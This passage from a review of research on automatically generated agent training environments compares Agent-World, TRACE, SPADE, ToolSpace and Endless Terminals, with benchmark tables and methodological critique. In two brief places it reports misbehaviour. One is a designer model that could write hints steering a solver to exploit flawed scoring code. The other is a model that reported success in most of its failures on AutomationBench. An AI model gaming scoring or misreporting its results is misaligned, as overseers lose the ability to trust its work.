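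A coding agent writes tools for each database, along with tests for them. A tool is kept if it compiles and passes more than half of its tests. This standard is lenient, since EnvScaler requires 85% and the agent is tested on tests it wrote itself. The result is 1,978 environments with 19,822 tools.

The system writes tasks in two ways:

- **From a chain of tools.** As in EnvFactory, the system first works out which tools depend on others, and here a model also rates how strongly. The system takes a random walk through the tools, favouring strong dependencies, and runs the resulting chain. Only then does it write a request that the chain would answer. Longer chains and looser dependencies make harder tasks, as does wording that hides which tools to use.
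- **From a program.** A model writes a request, a Python program that solves it using loops and conditions, and a second program that checks answers. The request becomes harder when it needs more tools, more branching or data from several sources.

An agent then attempts each task five times, and the system keeps the task if at least two attempts succeed. The finished tasks take more than 20 turns on average. ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-pro solved most of them only once in ten attempts. This is odd, because a task with a true pass rate of 10% would pass the two-in-five filter only 8% of the time. Perhaps the filtering agent was better suited to these tasks, or some of the final checks reject good answers.

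### Diagnosing the agent

After a first round of training, the system picks five environments from each of 20 categories and writes new tasks for them. The agent attempts these tasks, and GPT-OSS-120B reads the failed attempts and the error statistics. It ranks the environments in which the agent is weakest and describes what went wrong, such as choosing the wrong tool or updating a record incorrectly. The system enlarges those environments' databases, generates tasks that target these errors, and continues training with GRPO.

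Dong and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The models first imitated 40,000 trajectories from a version of ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.8 and then practised on about 5,000 tasks. MCP-Mark, in the last column, tests agents on services such as GitHub and Notion.

| Model | τ²-bench | BFCL V4 | MCP-Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 26.2 | 40.4 | 2.4 |
| AWM-8B | 34.4 | 40.0 | 2.4 |
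| EnvScaler-8B | 37.9 | 47.6 | 5.6 |
| Agent-World-8B | 54.6 | 51.4 | 8.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 32.4 | 41.0 | 3.4 |
| Agent-World-14B | 60.9 | 55.8 | 13.3 |

The τ²-bench column gives the simple average of the airline, shop and telecoms scores. The paper reports higher averages for its own models, 61.8 and 65.4, but doesn't explain how it weighted the three domains.

These are large gains, but most of them came before any diagnosis. The paper reports the effect of the diagnosis loop separately, both for Agent-World-14B and for EnvScaler's 8B model:

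| | τ²-bench | BFCL V4 | MCP-Mark, database tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-World-14B before the loop | 60.2 | 52.4 | 29.5 |
| After one round | 63.5 | 54.9 | 36.3 |
| After two rounds | 65.4 | 55.8 | 38.1 |
| EnvScaler-8B before the loop | 37.9 | 47.6 | 9.5 |
| After one round | 40.2 | 49.1 | 13.9 |
| After two rounds | 41.6 | 50.0 | 15.1 |

(The paper's text gives Agent-World-14B's τ²-bench scores as 45.3 and 50.5 instead of 60.2 and 65.4, but the gain is 5.2 points either way.) Every score rose in both rounds, and the loop also helped a model trained on somebody else's environments, which is encouraging. But each round also gave the model more training, and the experiment has no comparison model that was given the same amount of extra training on new tasks chosen at random. The gains may therefore have little to do with the diagnosis.

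Dong and colleagues also varied the number of environments from 0 to 1,978. The average score over four groups of benchmark tasks rose from 18.4% to 38.5%, with the largest jumps between 10 and 500 environments. The 18.4% is the score of the original Qwen3-8B, which had not been trained to imitate the teacher, so the full 20-point gain can't be credited to the environments.

### Practising one missing ability at a time

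*TRACE* (Kang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) diagnoses abilities instead of environments. A model compares an agent's failed and successful trajectories and lists the abilities that the tasks require, such as checking a condition before acting. For each trajectory, it marks every ability as unnecessary, present or lacking. Suppose that, among trajectories that require this check, the agent skips it in 60% of failures and 15% of successes, a gap of 45 percentage points. TRACE keeps an ability if its gap is at least 20 points and the agent lacks it in at least 10% of all failures.

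For each ability it keeps, a model writes an environment with the same tools and rules as the target, but where success depends mainly on that ability. GRPO trains a separate adapter, a small set of added weights, in each environment. Another component learns which adapter to use for each token.

On τ²-bench's airline and shop tasks, this raised Qwen3-30B-A3B from 32.9% to 48.2%. The model reached 37.8% when trained directly on the target tasks and 38.4% when trained in AWM's services. With GEPA, a method that improves the prompt, it reached 39.6% when Kang and colleagues gave GEPA descriptions of the same missing abilities. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 real software problems, TRACE raised the score from 26% to 41%, compared with 32.6% for the best alternative.

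Most of TRACE's lead over AWM seems to come from keeping the adapters separate rather than from targeting. An earlier version of *TRACE* reports that separate adapters scored 47.0% on τ²-bench, while a single adapter trained on a mixture of all four generated environments scored 40.9%. With the single adapter, the lead over AWM is 2.5 points, or about four tasks out of 164.

For SWE-bench, Kang and colleagues diagnosed the agent's failures on a separate set of problems from those used to test it. The main text doesn't describe such a separation for τ²-bench, so the agent may have trained to correct weaknesses found on the same tasks that later tested it.

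### SPADE: training the designer

*SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains one model, with a single set of weights, as both the designer of the environments and the agent that solves them. In Agent-World and TRACE, the model that writes the environments does not learn from the results.

The designer receives a document from a large collection and records of earlier environments that proved useful. It writes a Python program with the usual reset() and step() commands, containing the rules, the hidden state and the scoring. In one setting the programs are reasoning games, and in the other they are sets of tools with three to five user requests that arrive one at a time. After a test confirms that the program runs, the designer reads its own code and writes a hint of a few sentences. The hint may explain the strategy and the answer format but must not give the exact answer.

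The solver then attempts the environment 16 times without the hint and 16 times with it. The designer's basic reward is the difference between the average scores:

regret = (average score with the hint) − (average score without it)

In research on environment design, regret normally means the gap between an agent's score and the best score it could have achieved. Nobody knows the best achievable score in a newly written game, so SPADE uses the solver's score with a hint instead.

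With four attempts of each kind instead of 16, a solver might score 0, 1, 0 and 0 without the hint and 1, 1, 0 and 1 with it. The averages are then 0.25 and 0.75, and the regret is 0.5. If the solver always succeeds, both averages are 1 and the regret is 0. If the game is impossible, both averages are 0 and the regret is also 0. A designer rewarded only for making the solver fail would get its highest reward from the impossible game.

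Regret makes up only 40% of the designer's reward, and any regret above 0.15 gets the full 40%. The other 60% depends on how often the solver wins without a hint. That part is largest when the win rate is between 40% and 60%, and it falls to zero at 15% and 85%. The table applies these settings to two games from the paper and three simpler cases, treating the average score as the win rate.

| Game | Without hint | With hint | Regret | Designer's reward |
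|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fibre game, where the hint nearly gives away the method | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Audio game, where the hint narrows the search | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.76 |
| Medium difficulty, useless hint | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Always solved | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Impossible | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0 | 0 |

The audio game's win rate is 10 points below the range, so it gets 60% of the difficulty share (0.36). It also gets the full 0.40 for regret. The fibre game has the greatest possible regret but gets a lower reward than a medium-difficulty game with a useless hint. SPADE's reward therefore depends mostly on how close a game is to the target difficulty, and regret helps rank the games near that target.

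### What SPADE achieved

Liu and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models on games for 400 steps, with 24 games in use at a time and a new set every four steps. They compared SPADE with a fixed pool that each model had written beforehand, and with RLVE, a fixed set of 400 hand-built environments whose difficulty adjusts to the learner. The scores are averages over eight benchmarks of mathematics, science, coding and puzzles.

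| Model | Untrained | Fixed self-written pool | RLVE | SPADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 38.9 | 39.9 | 42.5 | 44.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.8 | 51.0 | 53.8 | 55.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 50.2 | 51.4 | 53.0 | 58.3 |

About four-fifths of the largest model's gain came from four sets of Reasoning Gym puzzles, which resemble the training games more than the other tests do. The model also gained 5.4 points on science questions and 4.1 on coding, but only about 1 on competition mathematics.

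In the tool-use setting, the largest model's score rose from 49.0% to 54.7% on BFCL's multi-turn tasks, from 49.0% to 52.6% on τ²-bench, and from 62.0% to 75.9% on ACEBench-Agent. Liu and colleagues compared these scores with other papers' published results instead of training a fixed-pool baseline. Their 8B model scored 29.5% on τ²-bench, well below Agent-World's 54.6%, but it had no stronger teacher to imitate.

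The ablations all used the 30-billion-parameter model and games:

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full SPADE | 58.3 |
| Different reward, based on departures from the solver's recent average | 55.9 |
| Two reasoning skills instead of six | 53.7 |
| No documents | 53.5 |
| No memory of earlier environments | 53.2 |
| Fixed pool written by GPT-5.5, with documents | 53.0 |
| Untrained designer and no memory | 40.5 |

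Liu and colleagues warn that the last two versions each differ from full SPADE in more than one way. But the version without memory and the version with neither memory nor designer training differ only in whether the designer was trained. Training it made a difference of 12.7 points, which is the paper's best evidence that adapting the generator matters.

The 40.5 is also almost 10 points below the untrained model's score. Constantly writing new games worked worse than using a fixed pool of games, which gave 51.4, possibly because the solver and designer share weights. Training the solver therefore also changes the designer, and without a reward of its own, nothing keeps the designer's games useful.

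The fixed pool came from GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, but the pool's benefit peaked around step 175 and then faded. Full SPADE peaked around step 300, and even then only about a third of its games had win rates between 20% and 80%.

### Tasks beyond the generator's ability

A model doesn't always need to be good at a game to design it. One example in *SPADE* is a word-guessing game written as a short Python program that picks a secret word and marks each guess letter by letter. A model can write this program correctly even if it guesses words badly. Agent-World similarly runs a chain of tools before writing the question, so the answer is available before anyone has to work it out.

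This works when a program can hide the answer or compute it in advance. It helps much less when judging the answer takes as much expertise as producing it, as with revisions to a contract. Filtering for solvability also limits how hard the tasks can be. Agent-World discards any task its test agent can't solve, so it throws out good tasks that are too hard along with broken ones. SPADE has the same problem, because a game that the solver can't win even with a hint gets no regret, whether it is impossible or just too hard for now.

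An agent can still outscore the model that generated its training tasks. GPT-OSS-120B, which wrote Agent-World's tasks, scored 55.0% on τ²-bench and 4.7% on MCP-Mark, while Agent-World-14B scored 60.9% and 13.3%. However, Agent-World-14B may have done better because it imitated ByteDance's stronger model. SPADE is better evidence that a model can improve by training on tasks it wrote itself, because its designer and solver share weights and no other model writes the games or hints.

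SPADE's results also suggest that the designer's ability matters. With the 4B and 8B models, regret was negative for long stretches, meaning the hints made the solver do worse. Regret stayed positive only with the 30B model, which also gained the most from training. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the designer can't produce an environment more complex than its base model can write.

They also prove a more optimistic result for an idealised version of the game. If neither role can do better by changing its behaviour alone, regret is zero and the solver plays every valid environment as well as its training method allows. This is because any regret left in an environment would give the designer a reason to concentrate on it and the solver a reason to improve there. But the proof assumes that every hint lifts the solver to its best achievable score and that the solver can learn to do equally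 well without the hint. The negative regret in the smaller models contradicts the first assumption.

The scoring code can also be wrong. For games, the automatic test checks only that the program loads and runs for a few actions without crashing. The hint writer has access to the code, so if the scoring has a flaw, it can write a hint that leads the solver to exploit it. That would raise regret and reward the designer for a faulty game. The tool-use setting also checks for requests that are impossible or already satisfied, which catches some of these faults.

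### Whether the mix narrows

A generator that learns which environments earn high reward may keep producing the same ones. Without documents to draw on, SPADE's designer produced the same rotating-maze game 41 times in a row late in training. Liu and colleagues measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct items a collection contains. A set of 100 games scored about 68 when the designer had documents and only 4 when it did not. An untrained designer with the same documents scored 70, so training reduced variety only slightly when documents were available.

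The reward alone didn't prevent the collapse, even though a game should stop earning reward once the solver has mastered it. A maze can stay usefully difficult for a long time while the solver learns less and less from it that applies elsewhere. Practising less varied reasoning also reduced the gain, from 8.1 points with six kinds to 3.5 with two.

Selecting from a fixed pool can narrow the mix of environments too. When Yang and colleagues chose tasks only for their predicted variance, each batch of 64 covered about 34 environments, compared with 37 under random selection and 46 under the full scheduler. With variance-only selection, the 4B model scored 29.2% on BFCL's multi-turn tasks, barely above the 28.8% from random selection. Choosing only for coverage gave 29.7%, and combining the two criteria gave 31.9%.

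None of these experiments ran long enough to settle what happens over many rounds of generation. Agent-World's loop ran for two rounds. SPADE used about 2,400 games in its main run and had 15,000 documents to draw on for new subjects, so it never came close to running out.

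## ToolSpace: tasks built from recorded tool use

In most of the systems so far, a model decides what the tools look like and which of them a task should combine. *ToolSpace* (Dong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) takes both from recordings of agents calling tools, mainly the tools of real services. Guanting Dong, the paper's first author, also led the work on Agent-World, so part of the paper's criticism applies to Dong's own earlier system.

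When a model invents a database and then writes tools for it, the tools often have different inputs and rules from those of the real product, so the agent learns to use an imitation. The order of the tools in a task is also a guess. Agent-World, for example, follows links between tools that a model has rated, without evidence that any agent has used the linked tools together. Tasks also usually stay within one service, whereas handling a single complaint at work may involve an email, a customer database and a spreadsheet.

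Agent World Model writes its tasks before its database, and EnvScaler starts from existing tasks, so Dong and colleagues aren't quite right that the earlier systems build a database first and derive the tools and tasks from it. Simia's simulated office tasks also used several applications. But Agent World Model and EnvScaler do have a model write the tools, so most of the criticism still applies.

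### From recordings to a graph of tools

Dong and colleagues collected more than 200,000 trajectories. They made some themselves by running agents on tasks written for real MCP servers, after checking that the tool definitions still matched the live servers. Others came from public collections such as Toucan, which covers 495 MCP servers. They dropped the general command for running shell scripts from the recordings of coding agents and kept the more specific tools. They kept calls from generated environments, such as EnvScaler's, only if the tool name and format matched a real tool.

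The recordings therefore show language models using tools, often on requests that another model wrote. They are good evidence of what Gmail returns but weaker evidence of how office workers use it.

The system turns the recordings into a graph. Each node is a tool with a particular pattern of arguments, so searching email by sender and searching it by date are separate nodes. The 2,042 tools give 77,760 nodes. Fixed rules, with no model involved, then look at each pair of consecutive calls for three kinds of link:

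- **Data link (69% of links).** The second call uses a value that the first returned, such as an email address.
- **State link (25%).** The first call changes something, and the second reads or changes the same thing.
- **Retry link (6%).** The first call fails, the agent switches to another tool, and that call succeeds.

The weight of a link from node i to node j is

w(i, j) = Nᵢⱼ / Nᵢ

where Nᵢ is the number of times i occurs in the recordings and Nᵢⱼ is the number of times j comes immediately after it. If agents read an email 200 times and looked up a customer immediately afterwards 50 times, the weight is 0.25. The system drops rare links. It also requires every data link to pass on a value that really came from the earlier reply, because two calls that both contain "limit=10" may have nothing to do with each other.

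The rules miss links between calls that are further apart. If an agent reads an email, checks a calendar and then uses the email's address to find a customer, the graph doesn't link the email to the customer lookup. Later steps partly make up for this by letting a new task take a value from any earlier reply.

### Databases only where tools change something

The system groups closely connected tools into 804 environments, using the configurations of real MCP services as a guide. An environment has about 11 tools on average, and common tools such as web search appear in several. What the system builds depends on what the tools do:

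| Kind of environment | Example | What the system provides |
|---|---|---|
| Tools create, change or delete records | Updating a customer's status | A full database, built and tested with Agent-World's method |
| Tools read stored records | Opening an email | A starting state reconstructed from recorded replies |
| Tools need no stored records of their own | Searching the web | The recorded replies themselves |

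Only 181 of the 804 environments contain a tool that can change something. For a sample of 500 environments from Agent-World's library, this approach would generate 1,218 files instead of 2,724. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the number of files doesn't directly measure time or money.

The drawback is that a stored reply works only for the query that produced it. If the recording contains a search for "Lindqvist annual report" and the agent searches for "Lindqvist revenue 2025", the cache has nothing to return. Reconstructed states have a similar gap, since a recording of one opened email doesn't contain the rest of the inbox. These gaps don't matter when the system repeats a recorded sequence of calls, but an agent that chooses its own calls may fail only because the recording lacks the data it requests.

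ToolSpace could fall back on a model for new queries, as Long and colleagues do in Trace2Env, but its read-only tools would then have some of a simulator's faults.

### A walk across three services

To make a task, the system picks a starting state and target numbers of calls and environments, then takes a random walk through the graph. At each step it considers only linked tools whose inputs it can fill from earlier replies or the current state. It picks one at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and runs it. If the call fails, or its effect doesn't fit the link, the system restores the state from before the call and tries another tool, abandoning the walk if it stays stuck.

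Suppose the target is four calls across three environments. The starting state contains an email from Mia Okafor about a second $80 charge, Okafor's customer record, and a spreadsheet of refunds awaiting approval.

1. The system reads the email, which returns Okafor's address and the complaint.
2. A data link leads to a customer search. With the address as input, it returns the customer number, C-218.
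3. Three links lead on from there: add a spreadsheet row (weight 0.30), create a calendar event (0.25) and update the customer's status (0.20). Nothing so far supplies a date for the event, which leaves the spreadsheet with a probability of 0.30 / 0.50 = 60% and the status update with 40%. The system picks the spreadsheet. The tool writes C-218 into a new row and then returns an error, because the email gives the amount as "eighty dollars" and the column accepts only numbers.
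4. The system rolls back, which removes the half-filled row, and tries the status update instead. This changes the status to "refund requested" and returns the full record, which lists the disputed charge as 80.00.
5. A data link leads from the updated record to the spreadsheet. The system now has a number for the amount, so the new row goes in without an error.

The finished chain has four successful calls and leaves out the failed one. Without the rollback, the half-filled row would have stayed in the spreadsheet and become part of the expected result. Real walks can be much longer. One on the project's website has 28 calls across six environments and needed two rollbacks.

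A language model then reads the chain and writes a request that leads to the same result, without naming the tools or their order. Here it might write, "A customer has emailed about being charged twice. Mark the refund request on their record and add it to the list awaiting approval." The system also generates a script that checks the final state, important states along the way, and values that the replies must contain. It then returns to the starting state, repeats the four calls, and discards the task if any check fails.

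This replay shows that at least one solution exists and that the checks accept it. It would catch many of the blocked tasks that Agent World Model let through. It doesn't show that the request gives an agent enough information, or that the checks reject wrong answers. Checks on intermediate states could also fail an agent that reaches the right result through different steps.

*CrossEnv* (Yu, Lan and colleagues, 2026) also generates tasks across several services and replays a reference solution, but it tries the checks on deliberately wrong results too, such as a missing step or an incorrect value. It then keeps a task only if an agent given just the instruction succeeds at least twice in five attempts, which is the same filter Agent-World uses. ToolSpace has a partial equivalent, because a teacher model must solve each task and pass the checks before its trajectory can enter the training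 data.

The two systems also differ in how they connect services. CrossEnv links services through things they share, such as a person or a city, and sets a goal in which information from one service affects what the agent does in another. It then corrects records that disagree, such as two addresses for the same hotel. ToolSpace relies more on running the tools. If a customer search finds nobody with the address from an email, the random walk has to continue somewhere else. A random walk can still produce a sequence that works but that nobody would have a reason to carry out.

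### Results on seven benchmarks

The teacher was Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It helped write the tasks and then solved them, producing 34,376 trajectories that passed the checks. About 62% of the trajectories had at least five tool calls. These longer trajectories averaged 19 calls, and about two-thirds of them used more than one environment.

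Dong and colleagues used the trajectories to train Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (35 billion parameters) and GLM-5.2 (744 billion). They also gave the smaller model a round of reinforcement learning (RL).

| Benchmark | 35B model, original | After SFT | After SFT and RL | Kimi K3 (teacher) | GLM-5.2, original | GLM-5.2 after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench | 8.2 | 45.8 | 45.8 | 44.8 | 29.3 | 54.7 |
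| SkillsBench | 30.7 | 42.4 | 45.3 | 51.9 | 56.7 | 67.8 |
| JobBench | 6.4 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 54.3 | 43.4 | 57.5 |
| τ³-Bench Banking | 9.3 | 34.0 | 42.3 | 37.1 | 37.1 | 43.3 |
| BFCL V4 | 60.0 | 74.3 | 74.8 | 69.1 | 75.6 | 78.4 |
| Harvey LAB (legal work) | 0.8 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 25.4 | 13.3 | 27.5 |
| OfficeQA Pro | 45.9 | 48.9 | 51.9 | 65.4 | 56.9 | 67.1 |
| Average | 23.0 | 41.0 | 43.2 | 49.7 | 44.6 | 56.6 |

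About three-quarters of the 35B model's improvement from SFT came from AutomationBench, JobBench (a set of professional tasks) and the banking test. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) describes the banking test, in which an agent has to find the right rules among about 700 linked documents and update customers' accounts.

*AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) draws its tasks from workflows that customers of the automation company Zapier had struggled to set up. It simulates 47 applications, and the agent must find the right commands itself. In one task, a Zoom meeting clashes with a calendar event. The agent must find the priority rules in a spreadsheet, ignore an email in which an outside partner claims priority, rename the lower-priority meeting, and post a summary to the right Slack channel. The task has 11 checks, six of them for things that must not happen, and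 failing any check gives a score of zero.

### What earlier training had taught

Dong and colleagues also tested 8-billion-parameter models trained from Qwen3-8B with earlier methods. The table shows three of the seven benchmarks and the average over all seven.

| 8B model | AutomationBench | τ³-Bench Banking | BFCL V4 | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 0.0 | 4.1 | 42.8 | 7.2 |
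| Simia | 0.0 | 1.0 | 20.5 | 4.0 |
| Agent World Model | 0.0 | 5.2 | 42.0 | 7.8 |
| EnvScaler | 0.0 | 7.2 | 47.5 | 8.4 |
| Agent-World | 0.3 | 6.2 | 49.0 | 8.9 |
| Agent-Reflex | 0.5 | 3.1 | 51.3 | 9.2 |
| ToolSpace, SFT only | 32.3 | 10.3 | 65.3 | 19.6 |

The earlier models' averages come mostly from BFCL, the function-calling test. Without it, none averages more than about 2.3%. Dong and colleagues conclude that agents trained in the earlier environments learned the form of a tool call but not how to combine tools across services.

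Results from AutomationBench support the idea that these are separate skills. In Shepard and Salimans's tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 97% of simple workflows with explicit instructions but only 1.5% of the benchmark's ordinary tasks. Models often stopped searching too early or handled only some of the items in a list. In 72% of its failures, Claude Opus 4.7 reported that it had succeeded.

But the earlier models had learned more than formatting. In *Agent-Reflex*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested mostly the same models on five benchmarks with generally shorter tasks. Qwen3-8B averaged 40.2%, Agent World Model 41.6%, EnvScaler 50.9% and Agent-World 53.6%, but Simia averaged only 30.2%. Better formatting alone also can't explain Agent-World's large gain on τ²-bench, where an agent has to follow a shop's rules through a long conversation.

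All-or-nothing scoring can also hide progress on hard tasks. Suppose a task has 11 independent checks. An agent that passes each check 60% of the time completes the whole task 0.4% of the time. Improving to 70% per check raises its completion rate to only 2%. The earlier models may have improved at individual steps with little change in their benchmark scores.

Yu and colleagues, a different team, report a second comparison on four benchmarks. Agent World Model's 8B model did no better than the original Qwen3-8B. EnvScaler and a reproduction of Agent-World did somewhat better on most of the tests, but their scores stayed low. On VitaBench, for example, the original scored 7%, EnvScaler 9%, and Agent-World 14%. Yu and colleagues' own 8B model, trained on tasks across several services, also scored 14%. Training on tasks that cross services therefore does not guarantee a gain as large as ToolSpace's,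 although the two comparisons use mostly different benchmarks.

### How much comes from the teacher

The models in the 8B comparison differ in more than the source of their tasks. ToolSpace's model was trained to imitate 34,376 trajectories from one of the strongest open-weight models. EnvScaler's was trained to imitate about 9,000 from a much smaller teacher, and Agent World Model's was trained without a teacher. A fair test of the tasks would use the same teacher and the same number of trajectories for every method.

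For the 35B model, imitation produced 18.0 of the 20.2 points gained. Reinforcement learning added 2.2, and more than half of that came from the banking test, where the gain amounts to about eight tasks. The reinforcement learning used only 653 tasks, which Dong and colleagues selected because the 35B model had solved them once or twice in 16 attempts. At a true pass rate of one in 16, about 36% of groups of 16 attempts would contain no success. The small gain is therefore weak evidence about how well ToolSpace's environments would work for longer reinforcement learning.

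Imitation may work nearly as well without a graph of recorded tool use. In *AssetForge*, Liu, Tang and Chen (2026) trained the same 35B model on 6,000 trajectories from generated business tasks. A model wrote the tasks from a description of the scenario, using ready-made parts for the applications, records and checks. The trained model's score on AutomationBench rose from 9.3% to 41.2%, compared with 45.8% for ToolSpace. When the task-writing model had to prepare those parts for each task, the score reached 30.3%.

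The two papers also report results for similar amounts of data. With a sixteenth of its trajectories, about 2,150, ToolSpace reached 25.2% on AutomationBench. The plainer version of AssetForge reached 24.5% with 1,500 trajectories and 27.2% with 2,500. So at this scale, ToolSpace's tasks had no visible advantage over tasks that a model made up. However, AssetForge had the advantage of running its tasks in AutomationBench's simulated applications, and it used a different teacher, GLM-5.3.

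Dong and colleagues reply that their method can't be simple copying, because their largest model beats its teacher, Kimi K3, by 56.6 to 49.7 on average. The average alone is weak evidence, because GLM-5.2 was already better than Kimi K3 on two of the benchmarks and equal on a third, so a model that combined the strengths of both would also beat the teacher. But taking the better of the two scores on each benchmark gives an average of only 51.3, and the trained model beats both models on all seven benchmarks, so it clearly learned something useful beyond the teacher's average level.

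This still doesn't show that the recorded links were responsible. The training data contain only attempts that passed the checks. If Kimi K3 solves a kind of task 40% of the time, the student is trained only on those successes and may learn to succeed more often than its teacher. The same could happen with well-checked tasks from any source.

### Observed links against guessed ones

An experiment by Dong and colleagues provides more direct evidence. They changed one part of ToolSpace at a time and trained the 35B model on each version, without reinforcement learning. The last column shows the average score across the five benchmarks they used.

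| Version | AutomationBench | τ³-Bench Banking | BFCL V4 | Average of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 8.2 | 9.3 | 60.0 | 30.8 |
| Full ToolSpace | 45.8 | 34.0 | 74.3 | 49.1 |
| No retry links | 43.9 | 32.6 | 72.8 | 47.7 |
| No rollback | 41.0 | 30.1 | 71.5 | 45.7 |
| Walk that ignores the weights | 39.6 | 28.4 | 69.8 | 44.4 |
| Links judged by a model | 37.8 | 26.7 | 66.9 | 42.3 |
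| No state links | 36.5 | 21.5 | 70.1 | 42.0 |
| No data links | 38.2 | 29.8 | 62.4 | 41.7 |

Observed links beat model-judged ones on every benchmark, by 6.8 points on average. This is the best evidence for the paper's main idea. But the version with model-judged links still achieved about 63% of the full gain, so most of the improvement apparently doesn't depend on taking the links from recordings.

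Even the 6.8 points may partly reflect a difference in the amount of data. A walk along model-judged links probably runs into more dead ends and produces fewer finished tasks, and Dong and colleagues don't give the number of trajectories in each version. Halving the trajectories in full ToolSpace lowered its AutomationBench score to 41.2%, more than half of the way down to the 37.8% scored with model-judged links.

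The losses make sense given what each test requires. Without state links, the banking score fell by 12.5 points, and banking tasks often depend on an earlier change to an account. Without data links, the biggest drop was on the function-calling test, where the agent has to put the right value into each call.

### More environments

Dong and colleagues also trained the 35B model on data from increasing shares of the environments. With about 50 environments, a sixteenth of the total, the AutomationBench score was 9.2%, barely above the original model's. It rose to 33.8% with an eighth of the environments and 45.8% with all of them. The banking score was 19.6% with half the environments and 34.0% with all of them.

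The paper presents this as a test of variety separately from the amount of data, but it does not state that each version had the same number of trajectories. Fewer environments leave fewer ways to combine them, so the smaller versions may have had less training data, as in Agent World Model's scaling experiment.

A further test checked whether the gains came from environments that resembled the benchmarks. On four of the benchmarks, training on the most similar half of the environments gave results within 1.7 points of training on a random half. This suggests that resemblance doesn't explain the gains, but the comparison leaves out the banking test, where the second half of the environments had made the most difference.

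*Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a 320-billion-parameter model that Shanghai AI Laboratory and several universities trained partly with ToolSpace. The model did well on office and spreadsheet tests, but it also trained on search, coding and scientific tasks, and the report doesn't isolate ToolSpace's contribution.

### The Pro benchmarks

The same method can make an existing benchmark harder. Dong and colleagues recorded tool calls in AutomationBench and the banking test, linked in outside tools, and generated longer tasks across more environments. Three doctoral-level experts reviewed the tasks and their checking scripts, and at least two had to approve each task. This produced AutomationBench Pro, with 300 tasks, and τ³-Bench Banking Pro, with 98.

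| Model | AutomationBench | Pro version | τ³-Bench Banking | Pro version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59.2 | 26.3 | 51.5 | 35.7 |
| GPT 6.1 Sol | 50.8 | 24.7 | 46.4 | 29.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, October version | 60.5 | 22.3 | 51.3 | 36.9 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 49.7 | 24.0 | 55.2 | 29.6 |
| GLM 5.3 | 52.5 | 22.7 | 40.2 | 20.4 |
| GLM 5.2 | 29.3 | 18.0 | 37.1 | 12.2 |

Harder versions were becoming useful. When AutomationBench came out in April 2026, the best model scored 9.9% on its private tasks. By autumn, the leading models were solving about half or more of its public tasks.

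Longer tasks could explain why AutomationBench Pro is harder, since models made an average of 56 to 61 tool calls on it, compared with 27 to 44 on the original. Dong and colleagues also attribute the lower scores on the banking test to longer tasks, but the average there rose only from 23–32 calls to 27–36, while scores fell by 14 to 26 points. Unfamiliar tools, vaguer requests or stricter checks may explain more of that drop. The original AutomationBench checks only the final state, whereas ToolSpace's scripts can also check intermediate states.

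The paper gives no Pro scores for the models trained with ToolSpace. Those scores would show whether practice on tasks averaging 19 calls helps with tasks that take about 60.

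## Generated tasks in command lines and code repositories

ToolSpace has to rebuild databases or replay recorded replies because researchers can't run most of the services behind its tools. Software work mostly avoids this problem. Linux and many public code repositories are free to copy, so an agent can practise on the same operating system and code that engineers use. A container holds all of it, and starting a new container from the same image (a stored snapshot of the files) easily resets the task. Many projects also come with automated tests, short programs that run part of the code and check the result, and these can score an attempt without needing a model to judge it.

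Full workspaces therefore became plentiful first for software, well before they did for office work, where somebody has to invent the documents and colleagues. For software, the generator only has to supply the task, the starting state and any missing tests.

### Endless Terminals

Gandhi, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Endless Terminals*, generate command-line tasks in four stages:

1. **Task writing.** The system randomly picks a category, a level of complexity and a type of user. A model then writes an instruction and a hidden note with the exact file contents and expected results. The instruction might ask the agent to count the errors in a server log by hour and save the counts as a table.
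2. **Container building.** The model writes tests of the starting state, such as whether the log exists, and a recipe for the container. If the finished container fails these tests, the model sees the errors and tries again, for up to three rounds.
3. **Test writing.** Using the hidden note, the model writes tests of the finished state. These must fail before the agent starts work, so that doing nothing never earns a reward.
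4. **Filtering for solvability.** OpenAI's o3 attempts the task 16 times, and the system keeps it if at least one attempt passes. About half of the candidates fail this check.

This produced 3,255 tasks. Gandhi and colleagues used PPO to train three small models on them. Each attempt scored 1 if it passed the final tests and 0 otherwise. The agent typed one command per turn and read the output, for up to 16 turns in training and 64 in testing. One of the three, a Qwen3 model, had already been trained to imitate 15,000 trajectories from a stronger model.

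| Model | New tasks from the same generator | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4.0% → 18.2% | 0.0% → 2.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.7% → 53.3% | 2.2% → 3.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, after imitation | 42.6% → 59.0% | 1.1% → 6.7% |

Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks written by people. The 7B model gained 43 points on the generator's own tasks but solved only about one more task on Terminal-Bench, which could easily be chance. The 8B model's gain, from about one task to six, is more convincing.

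The generated tasks are much easier than Terminal-Bench's. O3 solved roughly half of them on every one of 16 attempts, and their instructions spell out what the tests will check. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks look more like programming puzzles than the vague requests people make. Terminal-Bench also covers fields that the generator barely touches. The 8B model failed 77 Terminal-Bench tasks in all five runs. On 38 of these it stopped early with a wrong answer, often in a specialised field such as cryptanalysis or bioinformatics. On most of the others it kept repeating the same commands or ran out of turns.

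So the training worked mainly on the kind of task the generator produces. All-or-nothing scoring may also hide some progress on Terminal-Bench, as it can on AutomationBench.

### Planting bugs in working code

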